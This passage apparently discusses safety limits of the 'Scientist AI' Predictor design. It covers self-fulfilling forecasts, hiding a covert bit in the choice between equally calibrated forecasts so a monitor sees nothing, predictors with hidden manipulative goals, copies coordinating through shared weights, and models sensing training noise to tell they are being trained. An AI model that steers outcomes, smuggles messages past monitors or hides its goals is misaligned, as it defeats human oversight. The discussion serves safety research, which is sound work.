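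Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening if the AI publishes 80%, and a 30% chance if it publishes 30%. Either forecast would be honest. But the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.16 for the first and 0.21 for the second, so an AI that tries to get the best score will publish 80%, which makes the event more likely. Rubi and Johannes worry that a powerful AI might push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict.

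This also creates an unusually good place to hide a message. If two forecasts would each turn out to be right, choosing between them can convey 1 bit with no loss of calibration, so a monitor who compares forecasts with outcomes would see nothing wrong. A thousand such forecasts could carry the instruction in the running example if the receiver knows both options for each one.

In Scientist AI, the Predictor doesn't make this choice. The program around it asks what the probability would be if it published a given number q, and looks for a q that matches the answer:

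q = Q(event | the program publishes q),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. If several values match, the program chooses by a fixed rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest picking the one that commits least about the future, which is 30% in this example. A fixed rule leaves no choice in which to hide the bit. It works only if the Predictor answers the hypothetical questions correctly, and Fornasiere and colleagues call ensuring this an open problem.

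Sometimes no forecast matches the chance that results from publishing it. Suppose a pump has a 20% chance of failing, and its owner services it whenever the published forecast is above 10%, which cuts the chance to 2%. Any forecast up to 10% is then too low, because the chance stays at 20%, and any higher forecast is too high. Bengio and colleagues would have the program publish roughly the forecast closest to the resulting chance. In whole percents that is 11%, which is still 9 points too high.

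### Hidden goals

Rubi and Johannes also point out that training on historical data cannot distinguish an honest predictor from one that would manipulate events if it could. The predictions cannot affect outcomes already in the data, so both predictors would get the same loss. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect an honest predictor, because it is simpler. Both kinds have to estimate the probabilities, but a manipulative predictor also has to work out which number would serve it best, and that extra calculation does not reduce its loss during training.

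Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal could cause harm only by producing a coordinated pattern of errors, so the theorem already covers this case. In their design, a second component, the Explainer, also proposes reasons in plain language, and the Predictor judges them. They expect this to make a goal harder to hide, but they accept that the network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words.

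*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which discusses an earlier safety bound from Bengio and others, asks whether such guarantees assume what they are supposed to prove. The same question applies here, because a defender who already knew that C_bad × R_shell was tiny would know most of what the theorem guarantees.

The paper describes how to disprove the assumptions. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none would not confirm it. The paper also has a weaker result that does not need C_bad. If training brings the Predictor closer and closer to the posterior, and the total risk under the posterior is acceptable, the risk becomes acceptable in the limit. But no company can train forever, and this result does not establish when the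 Predictor would be safe.

The guarantee does not cover today's forecasting systems. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), an interview recorded in April, describes two kinds of experiment at LawZero. One trains small models from scratch. The other adapts existing language models and so loses the mathematical guarantees. The guarantee also covers only goals that arise within the Predictor, so it does not stop a person from deliberately building a sender or altering the forecasts after the Predictor produces them.

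### Predictors that model one another

An AI that answers as if nobody will read its forecast can still make a self-fulfilling prediction if there are others like it. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask such an AI to predict the price of computer chips. Each AI ignores the effect of its own forecast but takes into account that people will read the other's. It therefore has to predict the other's forecast, which depends on its own. The two can settle on a self-fulfilling price that neither would have predicted alone.

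Copies of one model could also coordinate without exchanging messages. A copy might reason that the others will make the same decision it does. It could then accept a slightly worse score on one forecast because later questions would be easier if every copy did the same. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will not produce such reasoning, but they know of no way to guarantee that.

The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it can't follow a plan that depends on stored notes, but it could still coordinate its errors through shared weights. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave groups of Predictors to future work.

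The release check raises a similar problem. The Predictor also estimates the harm, so a flaw that distorts a forecast could also distort the check on it. The theorem covers this case because danger is defined for the whole system, including the check, but this means that whether errors are independent matters even more.

### Noise during training

Bengio and colleagues suggest studying whether controlled noise in the training process could make their system safer. The noise might keep training from accidentally concentrating on dangerous predictors and so reduce C_bad, but they have not yet shown that it does.

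Training noise could make the model less likely to send hidden messages, but it would not limit how much the forecasts could carry if the model sent them anyway. If it worked perfectly, the service could publish exact forecasts with no hidden message. Noise added to the published numbers limits how much any sender can convey, but it doesn't make the model less likely to send messages.

A model might also notice some kinds of training noise. Researchers at LawZero found that language models can learn to tell whether their internal activity has been disturbed by dropout or by Gaussian noise. Developers have used dropout during training, and they sometimes add Gaussian noise when the model is in use. The researchers discuss whether this could let a model recognise that it is being trained, whatever data it sees.
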